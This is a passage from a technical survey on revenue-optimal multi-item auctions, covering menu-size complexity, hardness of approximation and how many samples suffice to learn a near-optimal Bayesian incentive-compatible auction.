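- Each item also has 23 small values, taken from a common ladder of 46 that runs from 0.016 down to 0.00008. Each rung is a ninth lower than the one above. Lower rungs are more likely, so every rung an item uses adds the same amount to its average value.
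- Any two items use clearly different sets of rungs. They disagree on at least 8 of the 46.

Otherwise the item is worth nothing. The high values add up to 1/9 on average and the small ones to 1/18, so the buyer's total value averages 1/6.

Selling the items separately at their high values earns 1/9. Selling them all as one bundle earns less. The sum of the small values is quite predictable, but most of the total comes from the rare high values, which are hard to predict. Proofs that one of these sales is nearly optimal usually compare its revenue with the buyer's total value, and here that comparison guarantees only two-thirds of the optimum.

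The remaining method alters the prior until the items fall into a few groups of identical ones, as in the unit-demand scheme. On this prior, the alteration changes the buyer's values by at least 1/486 ≈ 0.002 on average unless the number of groups stays proportional to the number of items. The seller must then discount her menu to keep buyers from switching to cheaper offers. A discount of d costs her a fraction d of the revenue, and the remaining switching can cost up to 0.002/d. The best compromise is a discount of 11–14%, which makes the total loss in the bound at least 22% of the optimal revenue. Kothari and colleagues put the barrier for all three methods at 8/9 of the optimum, a more cautious figure than this calculation gives.

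The prior itself is not hard, though. Kothari and colleagues suggested that a better upper bound than the buyer's total value might be the right approach, and Giannakopoulos and Hahn proved such a bound, which uses caps, in 2026. With every cap at 0.016, the top of the ladder, the average capped part of each item is smaller than what the item earns on its own, so the first term of the bound is 1/9, the revenue from separate sale. The second term comes only from buyers with at least two high values, about 1.2% of all buyers, and adds about 0.007. The optimum is therefore less than 0.119, and separate sale earns at least 93% of it.

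The same argument works for other priors of this shape. The seller compares the revenue from selling each item on its own with the average of the item's small values. If the revenue is larger, the seller sells the item separately, and otherwise puts it in a bundle. A harder example would need many buyers with several large values at once, as well as small values that cannot be grouped.

### Why small values matter to an additive buyer

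Two steps of the unit-demand proof rely on the buyer wanting a single item, and one of them can be adapted to an additive buyer. When the algorithm rounds probabilities, it in effect resets each value to 0 with a small probability δ. The published bound on the resulting loss grows in proportion to the number of items the buyer takes. With 1,000 items, δ would have to be 1,000 times smaller, and there would then be more possible rounded probabilities than items. But a simpler estimate shows that an additive buyer loses, on average, at most about a fraction δ of her total value. Once the values are bounded, that total is at most a constant times the optimal revenue R, however many items there are.

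Removing small values doesn't work for an additive buyer, because many small values can add up. The algorithm has to keep them, so the number of value levels grows like ln m. Each level can have one of about ln m rounded probabilities, which gives roughly (ln m)^(ln m) possible descriptions of an item. This grows faster than any fixed power of m. In the example, there are about 8 trillion ways to choose 23 rungs out of 46, but only 1,000 items.

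If small and high values came from different items, the seller could bundle the small-value items and charge almost their expected total value. In the example, though, every item has several possible small values and one possible high value. To earn revenue from the small values, she must sell the item to nearly everyone, and then she can't charge the few buyers with the high value much for it.

### How many offers a good menu needs

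A natural way to show that near-optimal auctions are complicated is to count the offers on the menu. This count, the menu size, is not very informative about exactly optimal menus. Lahr, Niemeyer and Pycia (2026) prove in *Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing* that with two or more goods and no cost of adding offers, the optimal menu is infinite for typical distributions. Suppose the seller adds a weaker version of an existing offer, with half the probability of getting each good at slightly less than half the price. It attracts some new buyers and draws others away from the original offer, and these effects nearly cancel. With one good, that is all she can do. With two, she can add a continuous range of weaker versions, each with probabilities adjusted to suit a different taste. The buyers who choose them form a region with a curved boundary, while any finite menu divides buyers along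 straight lines. A small change in the distribution near that boundary is enough to make the whole range profitable. If each item has K possible values, Kᵐ offers always suffice, one per type, but that number is exponential in m.

The best general bound on the size of nearly optimal menus comes from *The Menu-Size Complexity of Revenue Approximation* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Nisan, 2021). For an additive buyer with m independent items, (log m / ε)^O(m) offers are always enough to earn a 1 − ε fraction of the optimal revenue, even if values are unbounded. If ε is as small as 1/m, some priors need exponentially many offers. It is not known whether a polynomial, or at least quasi-polynomial, number is enough for each fixed ε, and the three authors disagree about the likely answer.

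Menu size is a flawed measure of complexity because selling m items separately, about the simplest sale there is, takes 2ᵐ offers, one for every set the buyer might choose. But a much smaller menu can earn nearly as much. Suppose 1,000 items are priced at 1 each and the buyer independently accepts each with probability ½. She spends 500 on average. If the seller instead offers only the full set for 470, she accepts with probability at least 97%, so this single offer earns at least 457 on average.

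Kothari and colleagues show how to do this for any set of prices:

- **Expensive items:** a buyer rarely wants two of these, so the menu lets her choose at most one.
- **Cheap items:** the amount she would spend on them is predictable, so the menu sells them as one bundle.
- **Items in between:** the seller sorts these into about 1/ε³ buckets. Each bucket contains either one item or several that the buyer is unlikely to want at all, and she may choose at most one item from each.

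The number of buckets doesn't depend on m, so for each ε the number of offers is a fixed power of m. Babaioff and colleagues had already proved that a menu of polynomial size can earn a 1 − ε fraction of the revenue from selling the items separately or in any fixed division into bundles. A polynomial-size menu is therefore enough to earn a constant fraction of the optimal revenue.

Kothari and colleagues also proposed a looser measure, the symmetric menu size, which counts only the basic offers of their unit-demand scheme and treats offers as one if they differ only by an allowed exchange of items. Selling at m different prices still counts as 2ᵐ offers, but a menu whose symmetric size is proportional to m comes within any fixed ε of it. Most menus, however, have no short symmetric description. If all probabilities are multiples of ε, there are exponentially many possible offers, and since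 a menu can contain any subset of them, there are doubly exponentially many menus. By this measure the unit-demand scheme needs only a quasi-polynomial menu, but nobody has proved even a subexponential bound for an additive buyer.

### Whether a large menu makes an auction hard

Even if someone proved that near-optimal menus had to be exponentially large, those menus could still be easy to find and use. Selling each item separately, for example, creates a menu of exponentially many bundles but needs only one price per item. Liu and colleagues also showed that even the best menu with a single bundle price can be hard to find exactly.

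Another approach is to count only basic offers and let the buyer combine them. Chawla, Teng and Tzamos (2020), in *Menu-size Complexity and Revenue Continuity of Buy-many Mechanisms*, study sellers who must allow such combinations. Selling m items separately then counts as m offers, and separate prices always earn at least a fraction of order 1/log m of the best revenue such a seller can reach. For a unit-demand buyer with arbitrarily correlated values, doing substantially better can require an exponentially long description in any encoding.

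A proof that every description of the optimal mechanism must be long could establish computational hardness, but no such proof is possible for independent items described one by one. The list of m distributions is short, and adding the phrase "the optimal menu for this prior" gives a complete description of the mechanism. Any difficulty must therefore lie in computing the offers from that description. Menus whose entries the buyer can combine also can't replace ordinary menus in general, because for some priors they lose a constant fraction of the optimal revenue.

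A buyer facing a huge menu also has to tell the seller which offer she wants. Without randomness, she must send a number of bits equal to the logarithm of the menu size, so an infinite menu would take infinitely many. Rubinstein and Zhao (2021), in *The Randomized Communication Complexity of Randomized Auctions*, show that randomness avoids this problem. Suppose the buyer should get an item with probability 0.6, which is 0.1001… in binary. The seller draws a random number between 0 and 1 and will hand over the item if it is below 0.6. The buyer sends the binary digits of 0.6 one at a time, and they stop as soon as one differs from the seller's. If the seller's number starts 0.101, they stop after the third digit, and the buyer doesn't get the item. Each digit differs with probability ½, so she sends two on average. Until they stop, she learns only that the exchange is continuing, and Rubinstein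 and Zhao prove that this doesn't help her cheat.

They extend the idea to any truthful mechanism for one additive buyer and m items, using on the order of m log m bits of communication on average. The mechanism's expected allocation and payments stay the same, and the buyer's values for the items may be correlated. In a two-item example where the optimal menu is infinite, the buyer sends fewer than two bits on average.

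| Measure | Separate sale at m different prices | Enough for a 1 − ε fraction of the optimum, one additive buyer with independent items |
|---|---|---|
| Menu size | 2ᵐ | (log m / ε)^O(m); open whether polynomial |
| Symmetric menu size | 2ᵐ | No subexponential bound known |
| Basic offers that the buyer can combine | m | Impossible for some priors, however many offers |
| Bits sent, with randomness | At most m | Order m log m, even for the exact optimum |

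*Simplicity in Auctions Revisited (2022)* reaches a similar conclusion with another measure, the number of questions about her own values a buyer must answer to find her best offer. If the price depends only on the number of items bought, a menu has 2ᵐ possible purchases. For an additive buyer, some menu of this kind needs only polylogarithmically many questions and earns almost as much as the best such menu.

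These results show that the size of a menu doesn't determine the effort of choosing from it. But they assume that someone can compute the digits of the buyer's probabilities, so they leave the computational question open. They do show that communication can't be the obstacle for additive buyers. It can be for XOS bidders, a broader class, for whom Rubinstein and Zhao prove that any truthful protocol earning more than 80% of the optimum can need exponentially many bits, even with independent items.

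However, small menus would limit how hard the problem can be. Suppose polynomially many offers were always enough for a 1 − ε fraction of the optimal revenue. Once the values had been bounded, anyone given a good menu could check its revenue by sampling random buyers. Apart from the randomness, this would put the problem in NP, and hardly anyone believes that counting problems reduce to problems in NP. Approximating the optimal revenue might still be NP-hard, but it would almost certainly not be #P-hard.

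### What a hardness proof for constant ε would need

The exact reductions rely on exponentially small differences in optimal revenue. A hardness proof for constant ε would need the answer to a hard problem to change the optimal revenue by a constant fraction. The size of that change is limited because the simple sales already guarantee 40% of the optimum.

The seller would also have to choose among exponentially many menus, since she can compare a short list by sampling. Whenever the hard problem has no solution, the proof would need an upper bound on the revenue of every menu, including those with lotteries. The existing proofs of Liu and colleagues obtain such a bound by starting from a prior whose optimal mechanisms are known and changing it very slightly. A constant difference in revenue would require a large change, so that argument would no longer apply. A flow between types could provide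 the bound, but someone would have to construct one for priors with no known optimal mechanism.

A proof that approximation takes exponential time would also need new priors, with items that differ from each other and a number of possible values per item that grows with m, as in the ladder example. The existing hardness proofs for one additive buyer use either items with two values each or identical items, and quasi-polynomial schemes cover both. If approximation were NP-hard on either family, every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. For different items with K values each, the scheme runs in time of about m^((ln m)^K), which remains subexponential while K is well below ln m / ln ln m, a ratio of about 5 for a million items.

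Hardness at constant ε seems less likely than an approximation scheme that nobody has found yet. The proofs that exact optimization is hard don't come close to providing the gap needed to rule out such a scheme, and the one prior designed to stop the known methods turned out to be easy to approximate. The strongest reason to doubt that a scheme exists is that the only general bound on menu size is still exponential. The result for XOS bidders also shows that independent items alone don't guarantee that a near-optimal auction is easy to run.

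Where a quasi-polynomial scheme exists, as for identical items, it has become harder to prove that no polynomial-time scheme exists. NP-hardness is not a realistic basis for such a proof, so researchers would normally start from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in the number of variables N. 爱范儿's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model refuted this hypothesis in October 2026. A proof would now have to start from a weaker assumption, for example that 3-SAT takes time 2^(N^0.9), if that is still true.

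## Why do polynomially many samples suffice to learn a near-optimal auction?

All the algorithms so far take exact probabilities as input. A real seller is more likely to have records of what past bidders were willing to pay. Suppose she has S independent draws from the distribution of each bidder's value for each item, but doesn't know the distributions. She wants an auction that earns almost as much from new bidders as the best auction she could run if she knew them.

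Gonczarowski and Weinberg proved in 2018 that the seller needs only polynomially many draws. Suppose there are n additive bidders and m items, and all values are independent and between 0 and H. The seller chooses an acceptable revenue loss ε, an acceptable probability δ of failing because the draws are unrepresentative, and an acceptable gain from lying η, which must be small compared with the other quantities. With a number of draws polynomial in n, m, H, 1/ε, 1/η and log(1/δ), she can find, with probability at least 1 − δ, an IR and η-BIC auction that earns at most ε less than any other IR and η-BIC auction.

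With one buyer, the learned mechanism is exactly truthful, and with one item it is exactly DSIC. The theorem also covers many kinds of non-additive bidders, as long as a small change in one of a bidder's m values changes her value for any outcome only slightly. For example, an item may be worthless to a bidder unless she also gets a matching one.

The theorem bounds the number of samples but not the computing time. One step of the algorithm requires finding an optimal auction for an explicit prior, which nobody knows how to do in polynomial time.

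### From draws to an auction

The algorithm has three steps. Here ε is the width of a grid, and the revenue loss that results is larger than ε.

1. Round every draw down to a multiple of ε. For each bidder and item, let W be the distribution that gives each of the S rounded draws probability 1/S. If ε is 0.1 and the draws are 0.37, 0.52, 0.58 and 0.91, W puts probability ¼ on 0.3, ½ on 0.5 and ¼ on 0.9.
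2. Treat these nm distributions as the true, independent ones, and find the BIC and IR auction with the highest revenue for them.
3. When the real bidders report their values, round the reports down to multiples of ε and apply this auction to them. If a bidder's rounded report contains a value that never occurred among the draws, replace her report with whichever possible one is best for her.

In the second step, the seller combines the draws for different items in every possible way. *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (Dughmi, Han and Nisan, 2014) shows that keeping each past buyer's list of values together and optimising for exactly those buyers can fail badly, even when the items are independent. For example, suppose a unit-demand buyer faces 10,000 items, each worth 1 with probability 1%, 2 with probability one in a million, and otherwise 0. Pricing every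 item at 1 earns almost exactly 1.

Now suppose the seller has the lists of 1,000 past buyers, each of whom values about 100 items at 1. She can price every item at 2 and add one ticket for each past buyer, which costs 1 and gives a random item from those the buyer values at 1. Each past buyer would pay the full value of her favourite item, so no menu earns more from them. But a new buyer will not have the same combination of values as any past buyer. She values only about one of the items in any ticket, so the ticket is worth about 0.01 to her. The menu therefore earns about 0.02 per new buyer on average, all of it from the 1% who value some item at 2.

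### Counting the auctions that the algorithm can output

An auction's average revenue under the empirical prior would be a reliable estimate of its true revenue if the seller had chosen the auction before looking at the draws. But the algorithm chooses the auction because it does well on these draws, so the estimate may be too high. Gonczarowski and Weinberg solve this problem by making the estimates reliable for every auction the algorithm could output.

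Each distribution W gives every multiple of ε one of the S + 1 probabilities 0, 1/S, 2/S, …, 1. There are ⌈H/ε⌉ multiples to consider, since the probability of the value 0 is whatever the others leave over. With nm distributions, there are at most

(S + 1)^(n·m·⌈H/ε⌉)

empirical priors. The algorithm always finds the same auction for the same prior, so it has at most this many possible outputs.

For a single auction chosen in advance, they use a concentration inequality for independent distributions. If the auction's revenue always lies between 0 and R, the probability that the empirical prior misstates its expected revenue by more than t is at most

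(4R/t) × exp(−t²S / 8R²).

As the number of draws S grows, the number of possible auctions (the first formula) grows like a fixed power of S, while the probability of a bad estimate for each auction (the second formula) shrinks exponentially. When S is large enough, the probability that any estimate is bad is therefore tiny.

Take two bidders and ten items, with H = 1 and ε = 0.1. The number of possible auctions is at most (S + 1)²⁰⁰. The revenue is at most 10, because each item is sold once for at most 1. For an error of t = 1, the two formulas give:

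| Draws S | Possible auctions, at most | Probability of a bad estimate for one auction, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 10⁻⁵² |
| 1,000,000 | 10¹²⁰⁰ | 10⁻⁵⁴¹ |
| 2,400,000 | 10¹²⁷⁷ | 10⁻¹³⁰¹ |
| 10,000,000 | 10¹⁴⁰¹ | 10⁻⁵⁴²⁷ |

With 2.4 million draws, the probability that at least one estimate is off by more than 1 is at most 10¹²⁷⁷ × 10⁻¹³⁰¹ = 10⁻²⁴. For general n, m and H, the number of draws needed is of order n²m²H²/ε² × (log(1/δ) + nmH/ε), up to logarithmic factors.

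Dughmi and colleagues had already used a similar counting argument in 2014. A description of C bits can specify at most 2^C auctions, so a number of samples polynomial in C is enough to estimate the revenue of all of them. If the items are independent, a short list of distributions also specifies the optimal auction for those distributions. Dughmi and colleagues observed that polynomially many samples are therefore enough for one unit-demand buyer. Gonczarowski and Weinberg extended this to several bidders, for whom the auction must also remain truthful when the prior changes.

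### Why the estimates are reliable

The concentration inequality needs its own proof because the combinations of values in the empirical prior are not independent. Devanur, Huang and Psomas gave a short proof, based on shuffling the draws, in *The Sample Complexity of Auctions with Side Information* (2015).

Suppose the seller has sampled values 3 and 5 for the first item and 7 and 1 for the second. The empirical prior gives equal probability to (3,7), (3,1), (5,7) and (5,1). She can instead pair the draws at random, which gives either (3,7) and (5,1) or (3,1) and (5,7). Each pairing is a set of two independent draws from the true prior, so the law of large numbers applies to it. The average over both pairings equals the average over the empirical prior.

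In general, there are very many ways to match the S draws for each item with the draws for the other items. With revenue scaled to lie between 0 and 1, if the empirical prior's estimate is off by 2t, then at least a fraction t of the matchings give estimates that are off by t or more. Each matching has only an exponentially small probability of being off by that much, so a fraction t of them rarely are.

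### Adding an optimum that the seller doesn't know

The learned auction earns about as much from real bidders as it does under the empirical prior. We still have to show that no other auction earns much more from them. The best auction for the true prior isn't among the algorithm's possible outputs, and the seller can't find it without knowing the prior.

The proof can still refer to this auction, because the true prior determines it before the seller sees any draws. The concentration inequality therefore applies to it as to any auction chosen in advance. Adding it to the list raises the number of auctions by one, which barely changes the number of draws needed.

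This auction takes exact values as input, but the empirical prior contains only rounded ones. Gonczarowski and Weinberg therefore define a version for rounded reports. If a bidder reports 0.3, this version draws a new value from the true distribution, conditional on it lying between 0.3 and 0.4, and passes it to the optimal auction. The replacement values follow the true prior, so the payments have the same distribution as before. The rounded version also charges each bidder mε less, so that she never expects to lose from the rounding. Its revenue is therefore nmε below the optimum.

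The seller couldn't run the rounded version because she doesn't know the distributions it draws from. But its estimated revenue is reliable, and under DSIC it is one of the auctions the algorithm considers for the empirical prior, provided bidders may gain slightly from lying. The learned auction therefore earns at least as much under the empirical prior, and so nearly as much with real bidders.

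### When truthfulness depends on the prior

The argument is simpler under DSIC, which doesn't depend on the prior. Under BIC, the learned auction might be truthful for the empirical prior but not for the true one.

A small error in the estimated probabilities can break the condition, as the optimal auction for two bidders and two items worth 1 or 2, with a revenue of 51/16, shows. A bidder of type (2,2) expects to gain ⅜ whether she tells the truth or reports (1,2). Suppose the seller estimated all the probabilities at ½, but the other bidder's first item is actually worth 1 with probability 0.51 and her second with probability 0.49. The other bidder then has type (1,2) with probability 0.2601 and type (2,1) with probability 0.2401. Lying gains the first bidder ¼ more than telling the truth if the other bidder has type (1,2) and ¼ less if the other has type (2,1), so it gains her 0.005 more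 on average.

The proof therefore has to control these gains as well as the revenue. For every possible auction, bidder, true type and report, the bidder's expected gain must be nearly the same under the empirical and the true prior. The example with ten items has 2 × 11²⁰ ≈ 10²¹ combinations of bidder, type and report. This count is exponential in the number of items but doesn't depend on S. The number of draws depends on the logarithm of the count, so the extra conditions add relatively few draws. The gains range from −10 to 10, twice as wide a range as the revenue, so the required number of draws rises to about 11 million.

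If bidders can gain up to 3mε by lying in the optimal auction, then its rounded version satisfies BIC under the empirical prior up to a gain of 7mε. But the algorithm looks for the best exactly BIC auction under that prior. The rounded version is only approximately BIC, so it might earn more than the algorithm's auction. To complete the proof, we need to know how much more revenue a seller can earn by allowing bidders small gains from lying.

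### The revenue gap between ε-BIC and BIC

Rubinstein and Weinberg (2015), in *Simple Mechanisms for a Subadditive Buyer and Applications to Revenue Monotonicity*, bounded this gap with a method for turning an ε-BIC auction into an exactly BIC one. The seller first gives every bidder a rebate of a fraction r of her payment. Each bidder then competes with simulated bidders for one of several simulated reports, as in the conversion by Daskalakis and Weinberg. As with a discounted menu, a cheaper report can attract her only if its price is lower by at most ε/r. If the ε-BIC auction earns A, the exactly BIC one therefore earns at least

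(1 − r) × (A − nε/r).

The rebates cost at most r times the highest possible revenue, which is at most nmH (a loose bound). With r = √(ε/(mH)), the rebates and the cheaper reports each cost at most n√(mHε), so the gap is at most 2n√(mHε). For bidders who are not additive, the bound is 2n√(mLHε), where L is the most that a bidder's value for any outcome can change when one of her m values changes by 1. For additive bidders, L is 1.

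Gonczarowski and Weinberg apply this bound to the empirical prior, which shows that some exactly BIC auction for that prior earns at most 2n√(mH × 7mε) less than the rounded version of the optimum. The algorithm finds the best exactly BIC auction for that prior, so its auction also earns at most that much less. The seller doesn't have to run the conversion, because the proof uses only the existence of the resulting auction.

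The table adds up the losses for the example with two bidders and ten items.

| Source of loss | Bound | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.00008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the learned auction's revenue | mε | 1 | 0.0008 |
| Estimating the rounded optimum's revenue | mε | 1 | 0.0008 |
| Rounding the optimum | nmε | 2 | 0.0016 |
| Requiring exact BIC under the empirical prior | 2nm√(7Hε) | 33.5 | 0.95 |
| Total | | 37.5 | 0.95 |

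With a grid of 0.1, the guarantee is worthless because the revenue can't exceed 10. To guarantee a loss of less than 1, the seller needs a grid of about 0.00008, which by the same count requires about 5 × 10¹⁶ draws from each distribution. The polynomial sample bound is therefore impractical here. Gonczarowski and Weinberg chose simplicity and generality over tight bounds, and nearly all of the loss comes from the comparison between ε-BIC and BIC.

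### Why the learned auction is only approximately truthful

The final auction is only approximately BIC for the true prior, since a bidder may gain up to 4mε in expectation by misreporting. This bound is 0.0032 for the finer grid. The seller could try to remove the gain by running the conversion on the learned auction, but with several bidders the conversion would need exponentially many draws to simulate enough types.

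*An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2019) reduced the conversion's running time to a polynomial in the number of types. Earlier versions needed the exact expected gain from every report, which is an average over all combinations of the other bidders' types. Estimating these averages from draws isn't enough, because even a tiny error can make a lie profitable. The new method avoids calculating them and loses revenue of order n√ε if no bidder values any outcome at more than 1. But with independent items, the number of types is Kᵐ, so the conversion still takes exponential time. Gonczarowski and Weinberg leave open whether polynomially many draws are enough to make the auction exactly BIC.

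With one buyer, the only gain from lying comes from rounding. The seller can remove this gain by discounting every price on the menu, as in the schemes for rounded values. If the gain is at most 0.0001, a 1% discount is enough, and the seller keeps at least 99% of the revenue, less 0.01.

Under DSIC, too, the learned auction is only approximately truthful, and the theorem compares its revenue with that of the best exactly DSIC auction. Whether its revenue is also close to that of the best approximately DSIC auction is open, because nobody has proved that allowing small gains from lying raises the best DSIC revenue only slightly.

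### A proof without counting

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2019) showed in *Generalizing Complex Hypotheses on Product Distributions* that the empirical prior as a whole is close to the true one in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. If this distance is 0.1, the expected revenue of an auction that earns between 0 and 10 differs by at most 1 between the two priors. This holds for every auction at once, so there is no need to list the possible auctions.

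They bound the total variation distance using the Hellinger distance, a related measure whose square for several independent distributions together is at most the sum of the individual squares. For a distribution with K possible values, the average squared Hellinger distance between the true distribution and the empirical distribution of S draws is at most (K − 1)/(2S). For all nm distributions together, it is at most nm(K − 1)/(2S), and the squared total variation distance is at most twice that. In the example with 20 distributions and 11 grid values, the bound on the average squared total variation distance is 200/S. With 20,000 draws, the total variation distance is typically 0.1 or less, whereas the counting argument requires 2.4 million draws for the same accuracy.

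Without independence, the seller would have to learn a joint distribution over 11²⁰ combinations of values. If all the combinations were equally likely, almost none would appear in her 20,000 draws.

In general, Guo and colleagues need on the order of nmK/ε² draws to estimate any quantity between 0 and 1 to within ε. They also prove that some learning problems with nm independent distributions require this many draws, up to a constant factor.

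### Correlated items

If a buyer's values for different items can depend on each other in any way, no algorithm can learn a near-optimal auction from polynomially many draws. Dughmi and colleagues proved this for a single unit-demand buyer and m items. They showed that for any H up to 2^(m/400), there is a prior with values between 1 and H for which every auction that can be described in at most 2^(m/400) bits earns only a fraction of order 1/log H of the optimum. The draws an algorithm uses to compute an auction also describe that auction, so earning more requires exponentially many draws.

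The prior contains 2^(m/100) types. Each type has a randomly chosen set of favourite items, all of which it values at the same power of 2. Higher values are rarer, so that every power of 2 contributes equally to the average. Two types' sets overlap only a little, so a seller who knows the sets can offer each type a lottery over its favourite items, priced at about half of its value for the lottery, and the other types will have little use for it. She earns at least half of the buyer's average value, which is of order log H. A seller with too few samples can't tell which sets are in the prior. If she treats all sets as possible, she earns at most 2.

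The seller can still earn a fraction of order 1/log H by charging the same price for every item, and she needs only polynomially many draws in H to choose a good price from the powers of two. The lower bound is therefore tight up to a constant, although it becomes large only for thousands of items. With m = 8,000 items, 2^(m/400) is about a million.

In the counting argument, allowing each bidder's ten values to be correlated in any way raises the exponent in the example from 200 to about 5 × 10¹⁰. If only pairs of items are correlated, the exponent rises to 1,200, and the number of draws remains polynomial.

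*Multi-Item Mechanisms without Item-Independence* (Brustle, Cai and Daskalakis, 2019) covers more general kinds of limited correlation. One kind is described by a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which quantities directly influence which others. For example, a buyer's values for an umbrella, sunglasses, skis and a surfboard may be independent except that they all depend on the state where she lives, which the seller doesn't observe. If each quantity has at most d direct influences, the number of draws is polynomial in n and m for fixed d, but it grows exponentially with d.

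Brustle and colleagues first estimate the prior and then build an auction that works for every prior close to the estimate. They count two priors as close even if all the values in one are slightly higher than in the other. Rounding values to a fixed grid is therefore unreliable, because 0.299 and 0.301 fall into different cells of a grid with width 0.1. Their auction shifts the grid by a random amount before rounding, so that nearby values usually fall into the same cell. For independent items, this approach gives another proof of Gonczarowski and Weinberg's theorem.

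### Learning simple mechanisms

Earlier results for several items covered only simple mechanisms such as item prices. Morgenstern and Roughgarden (2016), in *Learning Simple Auctions*, measured the complexity of a class of auctions by its pseudo-dimension. This is the largest number of value profiles that can each be given a revenue target so that, for every subset of the targets, some auction in the class meets exactly those targets. If the revenue is at most R, a number of samples of order (R/ε)² times the pseudo-dimension is enough to find an auction within ε of the best in the class.

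For one additive buyer and m items, the class of all item prices and all bundle prices has a pseudo-dimension of about m, up to logarithmic factors, so the seller can learn nearly optimal prices within this class from polynomially many samples. However, even the best prices in the class guarantee only a constant fraction of the optimal revenue. *Learning Multi-item Auctions with (or without) Samples* (Cai and Daskalakis, 2017) gives similar constant-fraction guarantees for several additive or unit-demand bidders, with polynomial-time algorithms.

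Getting arbitrarily close to the optimum in the same way would require a class with a small pseudo-dimension that contains a nearly optimal auction for every prior, and nobody has found one. Gonczarowski and Weinberg avoid this problem by using the class of all auctions the algorithm could output from S samples. This class grows with S, but slowly enough that polynomially many samples suffice.

For some simple mechanisms, the required number of draws is now known almost exactly. Teng and Wang (2025), in *Learning Optimal Posted Prices for a Unit-Demand Buyer*, proved that learning the best item prices for a unit-demand buyer takes m/ε² draws, up to logarithmic factors. The corresponding method for single-item auctions relies on Myerson's auction never earning less when the bidders' values rise, whereas revenue from item prices can fall when values rise.

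Suppose item A is always worth 0.5 and item B is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. The best prices are 0.5 for A and 1 for B, which earn 0.75 on average. If A is instead worth 0.6 a tenth of the time, a buyer who values B at 1 prefers A at those times, and the same prices earn 0.725. Teng and Wang show that the loss in revenue is small when the values rise only slightly, which is enough for the proof.

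The table compares these results for values between 0 and 1. It measures the loss ε as a share of the highest possible revenue and leaves out logarithmic factors.

| What the seller learns | Bidders | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| Best item prices | One unit-demand, independent items | m/ε², and no fewer (Teng and Wang) |
| Best mechanism | One unit-demand, independent items | At most m/ε⁴ (Guo and colleagues) |
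| Best mechanism | One additive, independent items | At most m²/ε⁴ (Guo and colleagues) |
| Best DSIC auction | Several, K known possible values per item, all independent | At most nmK/ε² (Guo and colleagues) |
| More than a fraction of order 1/log H of the optimum | One unit-demand, values between 1 and H, correlated items | Exponential in m (Dughmi and colleagues) |

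## Would a polynomial-time algorithm make learning efficient, and would efficient learning give the algorithm?

Polynomially many draws from the bidders' value distributions contain enough information to find a near-optimal auction, but the seller also has to compute it. Under a few conditions, this is the same computational problem as when the distributions are known. An efficient algorithm for explicitly given distributions would give an efficient learning algorithm. Conversely, an efficient learning algorithm would give an efficient randomised algorithm for explicitly given distributions.

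### From an algorithm to a learner

The only step of Gonczarowski and Weinberg's method that isn't known to be fast is finding the best auction for an explicit prior. Rounding the draws and counting how many fall on each grid value beforehand takes time proportional to the number of draws, and rounding the bidders' reports afterward is trivial. In the example with two bidders and ten items, a total loss of less than 1 requires a grid of about 12,500 values. The empirical prior is then a table of 250,000 probabilities, but each bidder has about 10⁴¹ possible types, so the linear program for the best auction is far too large to solve.

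Gonczarowski and Weinberg note that an efficient algorithm for finding up-to-ε optimal mechanisms would immediately make their method efficient. Their proof assumes a deterministic procedure that returns an exactly optimal and exactly BIC auction for the empirical prior, but a weaker algorithm would also work. If, under the empirical prior, its auction earns α less than the best one and lets bidders gain up to β by lying, then α adds to the other revenue losses and β adds to the gain from lying under the true prior. In the example, the other losses came to 0.95, so α can be as large as 0.05 before the total exceeds 1. The counting argument still holds because a deterministic algorithm returns one auction for each empirical prior, whether or not that auction is optimal.

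The counting argument also works for a randomised algorithm, even though such an algorithm can return many different auctions for the same prior. The seller can flip all the algorithm's coins before she looks at the draws, which makes the algorithm deterministic from then on. The argument then bounds the probability of unrepresentative draws by δ for every possible result of the coin flips, so the overall probability is at most δ too. The bound by Guo and colleagues gives a shorter argument. It covers the revenue of every auction at once and, after rescaling, every bidder's gain from every report, so it applies however the seller found the auction.

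If a bidder's report never occurred among the draws, the method replaces it with the possible report that is best for the bidder. Searching for that report among exponentially many could take too long. The seller can avoid the search by adding one artificial draw of every grid value to each distribution before she runs the algorithm, so that every rounded report has a positive probability. In the example, she adds 12,500 artificial draws to about 5 × 10¹⁶ real ones for each distribution, which changes the expected revenue of any auction by less than 10⁻¹⁰.

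The number of grid values is of order n²m²H²/ε², so if the algorithm's running time is polynomial in n, m, K, H and 1/ε, the learner's running time is polynomial in n, m, H and 1/ε. If the algorithm's running time is polynomial only for each fixed ε, as with a PTAS, the same is true of the learner's.

### From a learner to an algorithm

The reverse direction isn't in the 2018 paper, but it follows directly from what a learner has to do. Suppose an efficient learning algorithm exists and a seller has an explicit prior. She can draw as many samples from it as she likes with a random number generator. If an item is worth 1, 2 or 5 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, she picks a random number between 0 and 1 and records a 1 if it is below 0.2, a 2 if it is between 0.2 and 0.7, and a 5 otherwise. She then runs the learner on these samples as if they were records of past bidders.

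The learner's guarantee holds for every prior with independent values, including this one, so with probability at least 1 − δ she gets an approximately BIC auction that earns at most ε less than the optimum. She uses only polynomially many draws, so producing them takes polynomial time. This gives a randomised up-to-ε algorithm, and its failure probability can be made tiny because the number of draws grows only with log(1/δ).

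The two directions fit together only under three conditions:

- All values lie between 0 and a known H, and the running time may grow polynomially with H. Suppose an item is worth 10¹² with probability 10⁻¹² and otherwise nothing. An algorithm that reads the prior can earn 1 on average by charging 10¹², but a learner with a million draws will almost certainly see only zeros.
- The auction may be approximately BIC. If a solution for explicit priors must be exactly BIC, it still gives an efficient learner, but the learner gives back only an approximately BIC auction.
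- The running time is polynomial in 1/ε, not in the number of correct digits. Running a learner on artificial draws therefore says nothing about exact optimisation, which is #P-hard.

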